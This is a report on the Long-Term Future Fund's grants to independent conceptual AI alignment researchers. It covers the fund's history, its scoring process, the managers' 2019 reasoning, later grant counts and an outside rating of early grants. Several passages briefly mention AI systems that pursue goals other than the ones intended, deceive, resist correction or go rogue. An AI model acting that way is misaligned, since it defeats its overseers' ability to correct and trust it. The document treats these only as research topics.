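# Long-Term Future Fund grants to independent conceptual alignment researchers

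## The fund and the kind of research it paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants meant to improve the long-term future, many of them to individuals. In its later years it concentrated on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It was part of EA Funds, a platform for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Donors to the platform let people who know the field choose the recipients. The LTFF opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Some of those grants paid people to work alone, without the backing of a university or laboratory, on theoretical questions about AI for which nobody had a settled method.

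### From one manager to a committee

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs programmes for the movement, launched EA Funds in February 2017 with four funds. According to CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), every manager came from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, or Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy managed the "long-run future" fund and another for movement-building.

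Beckstead gave the fund's money to organisations, and his last recommendations, in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), sent about $917,000 from the LTFF to four of them. More than half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI safety. He then stepped down. In a statement that CEA (2018) published, he explained that he had expected to fund things Open Philanthropy could not, without spending much time on it. He had found fewer of them than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas had grown so fast. He thought the fund should be managed by people who had no other way to make most of their grants.

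A committee replaced him in October 2018. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members and Beckstead as an adviser. CEA hoped that a group would have more time and a wider set of personal contacts for finding grants. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists only four grants, totaling $95,500, in the committee's first round. The pattern of giving had changed by the November 2020 round, when all but one of the grants went to individuals.

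Wage became chair in 2019, and Asya Bergal, then a researcher at AI Impacts, took over in February 2021. The fund grew quickly under her. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she counted 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 grants totaling about $9.1 million from 878 applications in the year to March 2023.

Donors large and small funded the LTFF. By the time of an early progress update from EA Funds, they had given it $118,342, and recurring donations were adding $8,151 a month. In 2021 the managers also applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaker (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). In August 2023 the fund was short of money and appealed to donors to cover its next six months of grants. EA Funds had left CEA in 2020, though both stayed inside the same parent charity, Effective Ventures.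 In 2025 they agreed to merge again. At that point, Open Philanthropy was paying for the platform's operations but not for its grants, and gifts to each fund could go only to that fund's grantmaking (calebp, Robinson and Howie, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, 2025).

Nobody runs the LTFF now. EA Funds was still looking for a full-time leader in April 2026, but the managers decided to step back and close the fund. Its departing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017 and that the managers had other valuable things to do. He also wrote that, because of legal friction, some of the grants he had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar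 projects, mostly under the old managers' direction, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin heads the successor, which still accepts applications from individuals but emphasises starting new organisations.

### One application, from form to payment

A researcher who wanted to spend six months on a problem in AI theory could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund through a short online form. In one early call for applications, the fund gave the example of researching an open problem for a few months and producing some blog posts or videos at the end. It sought requests for between $10,000 and roughly $100,000, less than existing institutions were likely to give. EA Funds later described typical grants as ranging from $5,000 to $200,000.

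*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth 2021) describes the grant process from a recipient's side. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. Each application took him about a day, and he usually had a decision within a month or so. Most of his effort went into writing up his ideas beforehand on LessWrong, a public discussion site. He also relayed Habryka's rough model of how applicants won grants for alignment research. In rare cases, the application alone showed that the applicant understood the problem and had a real strategy. Other applicants had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had already put work online that showed the same things. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on their online writing. Habryka wanted people to write as if they were emailing him about their plans, rather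 than addressing the general public.

Until 2021 the managers considered applications in rounds, about three a year. In June 2021 they began to accept them at any time, and *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Jonas_, 2021) set a target of 21 days for most decisions and 42 for all. They did not always meet it. Bergal gave a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean across the fund's whole history was higher, at 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time.

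One manager, the primary investigator, looked into the application, took notes and proposed a score, after which the others could read the notes and vote. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) sketches this sequence in an imagined working day for a future chair. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained the scoring in a public question-and-answer session in December 2020. Each manager scored a proposal from −5 to +5, with zero for no impact, and the fund made the grant if the average reached about 2.5. Because the scores were averaged, an odd proposal that would have lost a majority vote could succeed with one enthusiast if nobody much disliked it. For example, if one manager gave a proposal 5 and four gave it 2, the average would be 2.6 and the grant would go through, although four of the five had scored it below the threshold.

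This arrangement weakened as the fund grew. Most managers worked between three and ten hours a week for the fund, and by 2023, Bergal wrote, a single manager examined most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer. She thought the culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". It is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar line of theoretical argument will lead anywhere, so decisions on this kind of work depended a good deal on which manager reviewed the application.

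A favourable decision was only a recommendation. The parent charity checked it for legal compliance and did its own due diligence before an operations team sent the money. Researchers received a stipend instead of a salary. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. Recipients had no employer, and EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* warned that many countries treat a grant as taxable self-employment income when it is a person's main source of support. Recipients had to pay income tax out of the grant, and many Americans also had to pay for health insurance from it.

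All recipients had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money. The managers looked closely at the results only if someone applied again. The Long-Term Future Fund said it would renew a grant when the person had made strong progress and working independently still seemed the best option for them, and it held renewals to a higher standard than first grants. The managers did not formally forecast what a grant would achieve. Habryka doubted that such forecasts were feasible for many grants, because five people who tend to disagree would need hours to agree on a measurable outcome.

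In its early years the committee published payout reports on each round, which often gave a manager's reasons for each grant. As chair, Bergal stopped requiring these reports and moved to a database of grants. She also let applicants opt out of public reporting. She defended both changes as ways to make more good grants. They also make the results harder to assess, because the public list of grants from her time as chair is incomplete and often omits the reasons.

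### Alignment and its conceptual questions

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend them to do. Much research on it consists of experiments on existing models. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund received a proposal asking for about $25,000 to continue work on a language model that handles chess. The applicant planned to improve the training data, make the model's behaviour less aggressive and build a simpler model for comparison. The Fund turned the proposal down but considered it among the more promising of its recent rejections. Other people can check the results of a project like this, such as whether the model's behaviour becomes less aggressive.

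Conceptual alignment research tries to define the problem and reason about it, mainly by argument and mathematics. One question is what makes a concept shared between two minds. Two people who have never met will usually agree about which objects in a park are trees, even if one is a botanist and the other is four years old. An AI system might not divide up the world in the same way, in which case an instruction to protect the trees might mean something else to it. A researcher could look inside one model for something that responds to trees, but that would be a finding about one model. It would leave open what makes an internal pattern a concept, or two such patterns the same concept. Answering those questions requires proposing definitions, proving what follows from them and checking whether they fit familiar cases. John Wentworth attempts this in his work on natural abstractions. Daniel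 Filan (2022), in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction.

A neighbouring area, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, choose and model the world. According to *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, MIRI has listed properties that a formal account should have and then searched for mathematics that satisfies them. Wentworth instead starts from things that already exist, such as bacteria and financial markets, and asks what kinds of agents tend to be selected by evolution, competition or neural network training.

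### Why so much of it fell to individuals

In this report, an independent researcher is someone who lives on a personal grant instead of being employed by a laboratory, university or institute to do the work. Wentworth argued in 2021 that alignment and the theory of agency suited such people unusually well because the field was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers did not yet agree on the central questions, the methods or what would count as success. He compared it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. A person with no duty to an existing research programme was free to look for a better way to frame the problem, but that freedom also made the work hard to judge. Wentworth warned that without shared standards, researchers would have to spend much of their time explaining why their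 problem mattered and why their tools might work, both to get useful criticism and to get funding.

The fund also had practical reasons to support individuals. In the 2020 session, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund agreed that entry-level posts in AI safety were very competitive, and one of them often saw extremely talented applicants fail to get doctoral places. Adam Gleave, a manager who was himself a doctoral student in AI safety, estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year and still supervise new staff properly. Habryka said other funders left a gap, because Open Philanthropy rarely made grants below about $300,000 and many private donors avoided individuals, since such gifts were not tax-deductible. CEA was set up to make these grants in a tax-deductible way, and the managers thought they were better at assessing people than organisations.

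The managers disagreed about whether people do better work alone, and none of this shows that they do. Gleave thought great work was hard to do independently and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others worried more about bad incentives in established institutions, especially academia. An outside participant objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had also started without mentors in the subject. That is a fair reply to the claim that solitary work cannot succeed, but it takes into account only people who succeeded. Wentworth's enthusiasm is open to a similar doubt, since the arrangement had worked for him. One manager thought most independent researchers would be more productive inside an organisation, but he called this a hunch and said he would like to see proper research on the trade-off.

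### Which grants count

The LTFF paid individuals for many things besides theory, including retraining for a new career and making educational videos. This report covers only personal grants for conceptual or theoretical work on alignment, including agent foundations. It excludes grants to organisations, even ones that do theoretical research, and personal grants for experiments on existing models or for general study.

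Doctoral students are a borderline case. They have a supervisor and usually some income from a university, but one participant in the 2020 session remarked that someone working on AI safety in an ordinary doctoral programme is in effect a sort of independent researcher, since there may be nobody else in the department working on the subject. This report counts their grants when the LTFF paid the student personally for theoretical work on alignment. The fund should then get less credit for the result, because the university also contributed to it.

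## What fund managers said about uncertain and distant payoffs

In 2019 the LTFF's managers explained their choices in unusual detail, in the payout reports for three rounds and in the public arguments that followed. Eight of the grants to individuals they recommended in those rounds, worth $230,000 in total, were clearly for theoretical work on alignment. Alex Zhu wrote the reasons for five of them and Oliver Habryka for the other three. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, so the reasons come mostly from the grants' supporters.

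### Reasons for eight grants

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. He described their work as deconfusion research, which tries to make muddled concepts clear enough to reason with. Kunapuli wanted to understand safe exploration by studying living systems. Most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down its ecosystem, even though both are so complicated that one might expect them to break easily. Srinivasan wanted a framework for proving what an AI system can and cannot represent, given its design and training. Zhu gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that can represent positions and lines of play but nothing as rich as a plan to seize power. Girardo drew on category theory and neuroscience to look for the basic elements from which a mind builds abstractions at several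 levels.

Zhu gave brief, nearly identical reasons for funding the three researchers. He found their research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with any of them. He made his fullest case for Srinivasan. He argued that developers can build powerful systems while relying on intuition about what those systems will do, and that competition gives them a motive to persuade themselves that a system is safe. If AI advanced very quickly, he argued, a single rogue system could cause human extinction, so it would be better to have proofs. This explains why a finished framework would be valuable, but Zhu did not estimate how likely Srinivasan was to finish one.

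Zhu recommended two more theorists in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *August 2019* (2019). Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 to study self-reference with tools from category theory and related fields. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), received $20,000 to work on how to describe a complex system at different scales. Zhu again cited promising directions and added that both men thought clearly. He also disclosed that Siegenfeld had been his friend since their undergraduate years. In April, he had similarly mentioned that he and Srinivasan had founded a company together. Readers could take those ties into account, but they could not check how much Zhu learned from a conversation.

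Habryka's write-up of a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner in April was longer and much less comfortable. Turner was a third-year doctoral student who supported himself by teaching and wanted more time for alignment. He had been working on impact measures, which are equations meant to capture how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, so that developers can limit the change. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. But he admired the way Turner worked and wanted other people to copy him. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading, and asked for criticism early.

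Habryka also wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size, without endorsements from researchers who were excited about impact measures. He worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and spreading philosophical assumptions he found dubious, but he did not spend enough time on alignment research to trust his own view over theirs. He was therefore backing Turner's habits while relying on other people's judgement of his theory. This makes sense if good habits carry over to better problems, but it also makes the grant hard to evaluate, because a failure of impact measures would confirm Habryka's doubts about the topic without counting against his opinion of Turner.

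In November the explanations were shorter, at a few lines each. Habryka (2019) recommended $30,000 each for John Wentworth, to build a theory of abstraction, and Daniel Demski, to work on agent foundations. Both had attended summer programmes at MIRI and had strong testimonials from researchers. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical discussion, where several leading researchers had engaged with them. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant. Demski's application was more specific than most about his first steps. He planned to spend the opening months finishing a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory.

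Seven of the eight write-ups rely on MIRI by name. Its researchers had recommended the applicant, responded well to his ideas, or were going to assess the results, and the institute had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship. The exception is Turner's write-up, though he too planned to work on parts of MIRI's research agenda. Relying on MIRI was a sensible way for busy managers to get expert opinions on unfamiliar mathematics, but it made the grants less independent of one another than their subjects suggest. If MIRI's researchers were wrong about which questions mattered, most of the grants could fail for the same reason.

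### Success as unlikely but valuable

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the rest. Habryka appealed to the idea while discussing how grantmakers should organise themselves, in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). He wanted several independent groups to look at the same applications because any single group would miss good opportunities, and he thought this would work as long as the groups warned each other about possible harms.

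The managers had tried something similar among themselves that spring. They began by voting on each application, but Habryka thought this favoured projects that everyone considered vaguely good and nobody was strongly excited about. Halfway through the review, they changed the rules so that each manager could propose how to spend 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a choice. Each also proposed how to spend a further 45%, and the group added up those proposals until the money ran out. With roughly $920,000 to give away, a 15% share would have paid for four grants of $30,000. The new rules produced almost the same list of grants, with one added and one removed.

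Later statements of the rationale were more direct. *Our grantmaking process*, a page from a team that had earlier made grants under the LTFF, compares the approach to a venture capital firm that invests in many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. One LTFF manager said the fund's main aim was to provide seed money for long-shot projects, especially in AI safety, that larger funders could take over once the projects were ready to grow. The same manager conceded that such projects are very hard to reason about, because nobody can run randomised trials on the long-term future and it is often unclear whether an action helps or harms.

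The comparison with venture capital is weakest for theory. Investors eventually find out what a company is worth, but researchers may disagree for years about whether a definition of abstraction was a success. Neither Zhu nor Habryka estimated the probability or value of success for any of the eight grants. Zhu called the research promising but did not call it a long shot. Habryka called progress from impact measures very unlikely, but he did not argue that the rewards would be enormous if he was wrong. He came closer to the hits-based argument when he recommended $70,000 for Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software. He wrote that the road to useful platforms would include many failed projects, and that low user numbers for earlier attempts should not put funders off too much.

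In August he gave another reason for accepting projects with obvious flaws. He could choose only among the people who applied, although he had many ideas for projects he would rather have funded. Often an applicant was one of the few people attempting something in an area he considered important, and he supported the project if it passed a moderate bar for quality. He estimated very roughly that the August round was 25% less cost-effective than the April one, but he still thought it a much better use of money than giving to the largest organisations in the field. This argument from scarcity can justify a project with ordinary chances of success, provided that hardly anyone else is working on the problem.

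### When results might arrive

Zhu and Habryka did not predict in any of the eight write-ups when the research would make AI safer. Where they mentioned a period, it was the time the money would cover. Zhu expected Gietelink Oldenziel's grant to last about a year and a half, which works out at $20,000 a year. Turner had asked for support for one or more academic terms. Any benefit from the research could take far longer to arrive.

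Gooen, a grant recipient, gave a clearer answer. When a commenter suggested that he build a profitable company first and do his research inside it, he replied that he was working to a horizon of about 10 to 30 years and that starting a business could easily take 6 to 20 of them. When asked whether the horizon came from his estimate of when AI would match human abilities, he said it basically did, though he had shortened it a little to give more weight to futures that people could still influence. No manager in the same discussion gave a comparable figure for the theoretical grants, although the same consideration applies to those grants.

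Habryka came closest to stating a view on timing in August 2019, when he quoted another researcher on the value of simple ideas. In that researcher's view, conceptual work pays off in two stages. First, a clearly stated problem helps future graduate students notice a danger they would otherwise have walked into, even without difficult mathematics. Solutions that engineers can build into a real system come later, and the safety they add "may be a long time coming".

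The distinction is useful because the early benefit can be observed within months. Habryka had just seen an example in a paper that Joar Skalse had written with several others, most of whom were new to research. The paper explained how training can produce a system that pursues different goals from those its developers intended. Months later, Habryka was still using its terminology, and he had noticed other researchers he respected referring to it with approval. He called it probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous year. His best guess was that conceptual clarification of this sort was the most important kind of alignment research, and it was the kind he most wanted to fund. He had observed a change in how researchers thought, but this did not show whether a deployed system would ever be safer as a result, and he did not say how long it would take to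 find out.

### Learning about people and helping them in

A grant can also be worthwhile because of what the funder learns from it. *Our grantmaking process* gives an example, the LTFF's early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The LTFF gave him $39,000 in April 2019. Other funders were sceptical of that kind of public communication at the time. According to the page, the team made the grant partly to find out whether the approach could work, but it described this motive after the approach had turned out well.

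Managers said less about using grants to learn about people. Zhu noted that Siegenfeld would publish a paper, and that MIRI's assessment of it would help him decide what to do next. Habryka was more explicit about Tegan McCaslin, an AI forecasting researcher who received $30,000. He wanted her to have enough money to live on while she looked for the right place to work. He had read only a little of her research and wrote that his opinion of it was not the reason for the grant. If she applied again in six months to continue working independently, he would spend much more time reading her work.

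Habryka took the same attitude to the whole portfolio. A commenter asked what success would look like for each grant and whether the managers planned to follow up. He answered that thorough follow-ups would take more time than any of the managers had. He expected many recipients to reapply, and thought he would judge their past work more carefully then, with new money at stake. This plan would miss recipients who did not reapply. Some of them will have given up and others will have found good jobs, so leaving them out could make the fund look either better or worse than it was.

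A grant can also aim to help someone enter the field. In November 2019 Habryka recommended $43,000 for Vojtěch Kovařík, who had done research in mathematics and game theory and wanted to move into AI safety. Kovařík planned to spend a year visiting research groups and trying out directions. He had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where a researcher thought he had done well. Habryka did not name a theory that he expected Kovařík to produce. The grant would succeed if Kovařík became a capable safety researcher, even if none of his ideas from that year lasted.

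Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 in April to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Habryka was less confident about this grant than any other he recommended in that round, and he accepted less thorough vetting partly because it was the smallest. He thought time to reflect was especially valuable for people on an ordinary academic path, which might otherwise push them straight into making AI more capable.

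In practice the aims overlapped. The fund listed Skalse's $10,000 grant as a way for him to learn machine learning and become productive in safety research sooner, but Habryka justified it mainly by the conceptual paper Skalse had already helped write. Such overlap makes failure harder to recognise, though it isn't a fault in a grant. A researcher can learn from working on a theory that leads nowhere, and the funder can learn from supporting someone who later leaves the field.

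### The argument over the April 2019 grants

The April decisions drew more than 180 comments on the EA Forum. Many readers praised the detail, and one found the write-ups more informative than a typical GiveWell report. The strongest criticism concerned two grants unrelated to alignment theory. One was $28,000 to give winners of mathematical olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning. The other was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who had burned out after working in the community and wanted to help others avoid the same thing. Private donors eventually paid for both. CEA had found that Lee's original grant did not meet its legal requirements, and it had not yet decided on the books.

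The theoretical grants drew little criticism. One commenter listed Kunapuli's among those he doubted, without giving a reason. Another objected to Lee's grant but thought Zhu's grants might be a good way to let promising new people try something. But most of the general objections apply at least as strongly to theory.

Several people disliked the role of personal connections. Habryka had said that he rejected some good plans because he lacked the time to assess the applicant, and that this probably explained why so many successful applicants were people the managers already knew. One commenter wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not key to getting money. Another complained that organisations had a history of giving easy money, "essentially sinecures", to members of the San Francisco Bay Area community.

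Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen recipients he had written up. He said it mattered more that someone whose judgement the managers trusted had recommended them, or that they had shown good judgement in public discussion. In response to a commenter who thought most of the managers lived in the Bay Area, he said that he was the only one there full-time and that CEA had chosen the team partly so that their networks would not overlap. He also denied meeting applicants at parties, which he rarely attended. He knew people from working on problems with them, and he considered a few hours of that better evidence than an interview. He later explained that managers noted any conflict of interest in a shared spreadsheet, where their colleagues decided whether they should withdraw from the vote.

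Some critics proposed assessing applications without names, or appointing managers with more time. Habryka estimated that interviewing an unknown applicant and collecting opinions on their work took at least five extra hours, and often ten. Without that effort, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. For a round of about 100 applications, he estimated that this would add 250 to 500 hours to the 80 or so that the managers already spent. One critic thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the community needed more people who could assess grants, but said that very few had both a record of good judgement in this area and no other full-time job.

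His figures explain the bias towards familiar people but do not remove it. Unlike an applicant who can show a stranger a working product, someone with half a theory needs a reader willing to spend hours on it, and such readers are easier to find from inside the network. Public writing was the main way around this, and Wentworth's grant later that year shows that it could work, although he had also met MIRI's researchers in person.

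The dispute about evidence began with the olympiad books. One critic argued that effective altruism promises evidence and careful analysis, and that a grant without hard evidence should at least come with a strong argument. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe will do the most good, even when their evidence is hard to communicate. He said they should then work hard to explain themselves and look for facts that would change their minds. He guessed, but was not confident, that most donors wanted the fund to take risks. This is a reasonable defence of expert judgement, but donors had to trust managers whose record they could not yet examine. One reader went through the comments and counted four grants, worth $138,000 in total, that several people thought too uncertain to justify. He suggested that the fund follow up with recipients and publish what it learned.

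Other comments concerned work that the managers might not be able to assess. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an unsuccessful applicant, suggested that the fund send proposals on unfamiliar subjects to outside reviewers, as scientific funders do. It also warned that reviewers tend to favour their own field. Habryka said that his opinion had been only one part of the decision, and that he hoped public discussion would help him and other grantmakers understand areas they knew less well. The fund already had something like outside review for theory, because it drew on MIRI's opinions, but these reviewers came from the community whose ideas the applicants were developing.

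Commenters also asked about the process. One pointed out that detailed reasons for individual grants could give the impression that one person had decided each grant, and asked whether all applicants had gone through the same steps. Another asked for a list of projects that had narrowly missed funding. Habryka described the voting but would not name rejected applicants without their permission. Instead, he offered public feedback to anyone who asked in the thread, and several people did. A few readers feared that hostile comments would lead grantmakers to explain less, but Habryka was happy with the discussion overall.

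### Changes of manager and of mind

The managers who had made the 2019 grants soon became less involved in the fund. Zhu left early in 2020. Habryka had promised fuller explanations of the November grants within a few weeks, but in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) he reported that the pandemic had disrupted his plans. He was also spending less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could achieve at the margin. He had already disagreed with his colleagues in August 2019, when he wrote up three grants, none of them for alignment theory, that he thought he might not have made alone. He had also failed to secure three others that he considered better than many of those the fund did make.

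The fund then recruited Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal for their backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, according to *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020). Gleave's doubts about solitary research would have changed the case for several of the earlier grants. Zhu and Habryka did not consider in any of the eight write-ups from 2019 whether an organisation would suit the applicant better. They asked whether a person's ideas or habits were good, and assumed that money and free time would help.

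Bergal wrote in 2023 that the fund had struggled to hire managers with expertise in alignment, because such people generally wanted to do their own research. She was not convinced that they should do otherwise, and thought her doubt had made her worse at recruiting them. The problem is especially difficult for conceptual work, because few people are good at telling a deep idea from a confused one, and reviewing applications takes them away from the research that the fund exists to support.

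By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was much larger and explained its grantmaking to donors differently. Its fundraising appeal that year used invented but representative grants to show what it could afford at different levels of funding. *The grant decision boundary* described disguised versions of real applications that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. Such examples give donors a fair idea of what additional money might fund, and they protect applicants' privacy. But readers can't use them to check what became of a researcher's work three years later, as they can with Turner or Wentworth.

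The fund's last lead gave practical reasons for closing it in 2026, which do not amount to a verdict on theoretical research. But the successor fund emphasises new organisations, whereas in 2019 a manager who enjoyed someone's ideas could recommend $30,000 and leave that person alone to think.

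## What the grant records and an outside evaluation show

The LTFF made at least 31 personal grants for conceptual or theoretical work on alignment, worth about $1.43 million, in 2019 and two later periods for which it published detailed lists. Eight of these grants were from 2019. The median grant was $30,000, and John Wentworth received more than a quarter of the money. These figures leave out 2020, 2021 and everything after January 2024, so the true total is higher.

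### Counting the theoretical grants

EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants that the platform's funds recommended between 2017 and 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s payout reports are narrower in scope, but they give totals for each period and briefly state what most grants were for. The LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and another 141 worth $5.36 million over the next eleven months. Its grants from January 2022 up to January 2024 account for about half of everything the fund gave away in its lifetime.

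A personal grant counts as theoretical here if its public summary describes work mainly on theory, definitions or a recognised theoretical subject. Grants shared by a few people count, but workshops and teaching do not. Neither does a grant with a summary as broad as "AI alignment research", because an outsider can't tell how the recipient planned to do it.

Three cases show where the rule is unreliable. Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues received $125,000 in May 2022 to investigate why neural networks develop modularity, meaning parts that work more or less separately. The rule excludes this grant because they could have done the work by experiment or by argument. It includes the $72,560 Bushnaq received in January 2023 for two people to find formalisms for modularity, and two payments of about $32,000 for the same purpose in May. The grants may differ more in their wording than in the work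 they funded.

Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year of his doctorate at the University of Waterloo. He was extending AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, to agents that can reason about themselves. About two-thirds of the money paid for tuition. This report still includes the grant, as it does other grants to doctoral students for theoretical work.

Zachary Furman received $40,000 for six months in a research group at the University of Melbourne. His subjects were singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and developmental interpretability, which examines how structure forms inside a network as it trains. This grant is excluded because half of its description concerns trained networks, though a mathematician might reasonably include it.

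| Period | Theoretical grants | Total | Median grant | Share of the fund's grant money | Share under a looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, August and November 2019 | 8 | $230,000 | $30,000 | 13% (April and August only) | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 17 | $856,757 | $30,000 | 7% | 13% |
| May 2023 to January 2024 | 6 | $343,762 | $32,001 | at least 6% | at least 10% |

The shares in the last row are minimums because they compare grants up to January with the fund's spending up to March. The 2019 share also depends on the record used. The Long-Term Future Fund first announced $923,150 for the April round but later reported a total of $875,150. The $48,000 difference is the sum of two grants that private donors took over. The table uses the lower figure.

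Under the strict rule, theory's share of the money roughly halved after 2019, but shorter grant descriptions may explain most of this apparent decline. The managers explained the 2019 grants at length, which makes them easy to classify, whereas most of the later ones come with a single sentence. The looser rule, which admits mixed and ambiguous summaries, adds 13 grants worth about $667,000 for 2022–23 and brings the share back to 13%. These include $50,000 for Charlie Steiner to research value learning and $220,000 for Alex Turner to work on interpretability and a theory of how training shapes values. Even under the strict rule, the fund's grants for theory grew from about $19,000 a month in 2019 to about $54,000 a month in 2022–23.

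The 17 grants from that period funded varied work. Steve Petersen received $20,815 to study the foundations of agency, and Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 towards a doctorate on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 to develop a research agenda on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction. The smallest grant was $8,000, for Alex Altair to develop a framework of optimisation, and the largest was $180,000, for Wentworth.

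Fourteen of the 17 summaries give a length, and half of those grants were for six months. The longest, Vanessa Kosoy's, was for two years. Her $100,000 covered half of her stipend, and MIRI paid the rest. Pay varied widely. Wentworth's grant came to $15,000 a month, and Alfred Harwood's, for work on decision theory, came to about $1,800. The managers often offered about 70% of what they thought a person could earn in industry in the same place, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to how promising they thought the theory was.

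Some researchers received several grants. In the rounds counted here, Wentworth received $30,000, then $180,000, then $200,000. Kosoy had already received about $100,000 in late 2020. By April 2023 the fund had approved at least one grant for Turner in every year since 2019. Other recipients moved away from conceptual work. Nicky Pochinkov received $50,000 in 2022 for what the summary called theoretical alignment research and, a year later, $71,695 for work on the structure and goals of language models.

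Of the eight people funded for theory in 2019, only Wentworth and Turner appear by name in the 2022–23 list. The other six may have given up, found jobs or other funders, or asked for anonymity.

### Sempere's ratings of the early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere rated grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. He was looking into whether effective altruism projects could be evaluated more, and Ozzie Gooen, one of the April recipients, had suggested that he start with the LTFF.

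Sempere deliberately kept his method quick. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and drew what conclusions he could. He consulted few other people, partly to find out how much an outsider could learn without them. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also did not evaluate grants if people had told him about them privately without expecting him to use the information in an evaluation. With the five excluded grants added back, his sample comes to $998,650, only $20,000 less than the fund originally announced for the two rounds.

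| Sempere's rating | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| About as good as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Short of what was hoped | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to tell | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40%. That seems low given his own table, in which the top two categories hold 48% of the grants and about 41% of the money. The six obscure projects in the last row are a bigger source of uncertainty. If all six failed, the success rate by number of grants stays at 48%, and if all six succeeded, it rises to 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several recipients had produced work that was unpublished,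 hard to find or hard for an outsider to read.

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants, neither of them for research. He rated Robert Miles's $39,000 grant for videos about AI safety as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he applied, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere thought the grant's value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, based largely on the organiser's account of how the money had kept it open.

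Sempere kept the remaining ratings private because he thought publishing them could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that a mistaken rating would do the most damage to the person rated. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, and some told him it was at least somewhat useful. The executive director of EA Funds publicly welcomed the exercise and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough upvotes from readers, whatever its conclusion. One 2019 recipient offered to have their own rating published.

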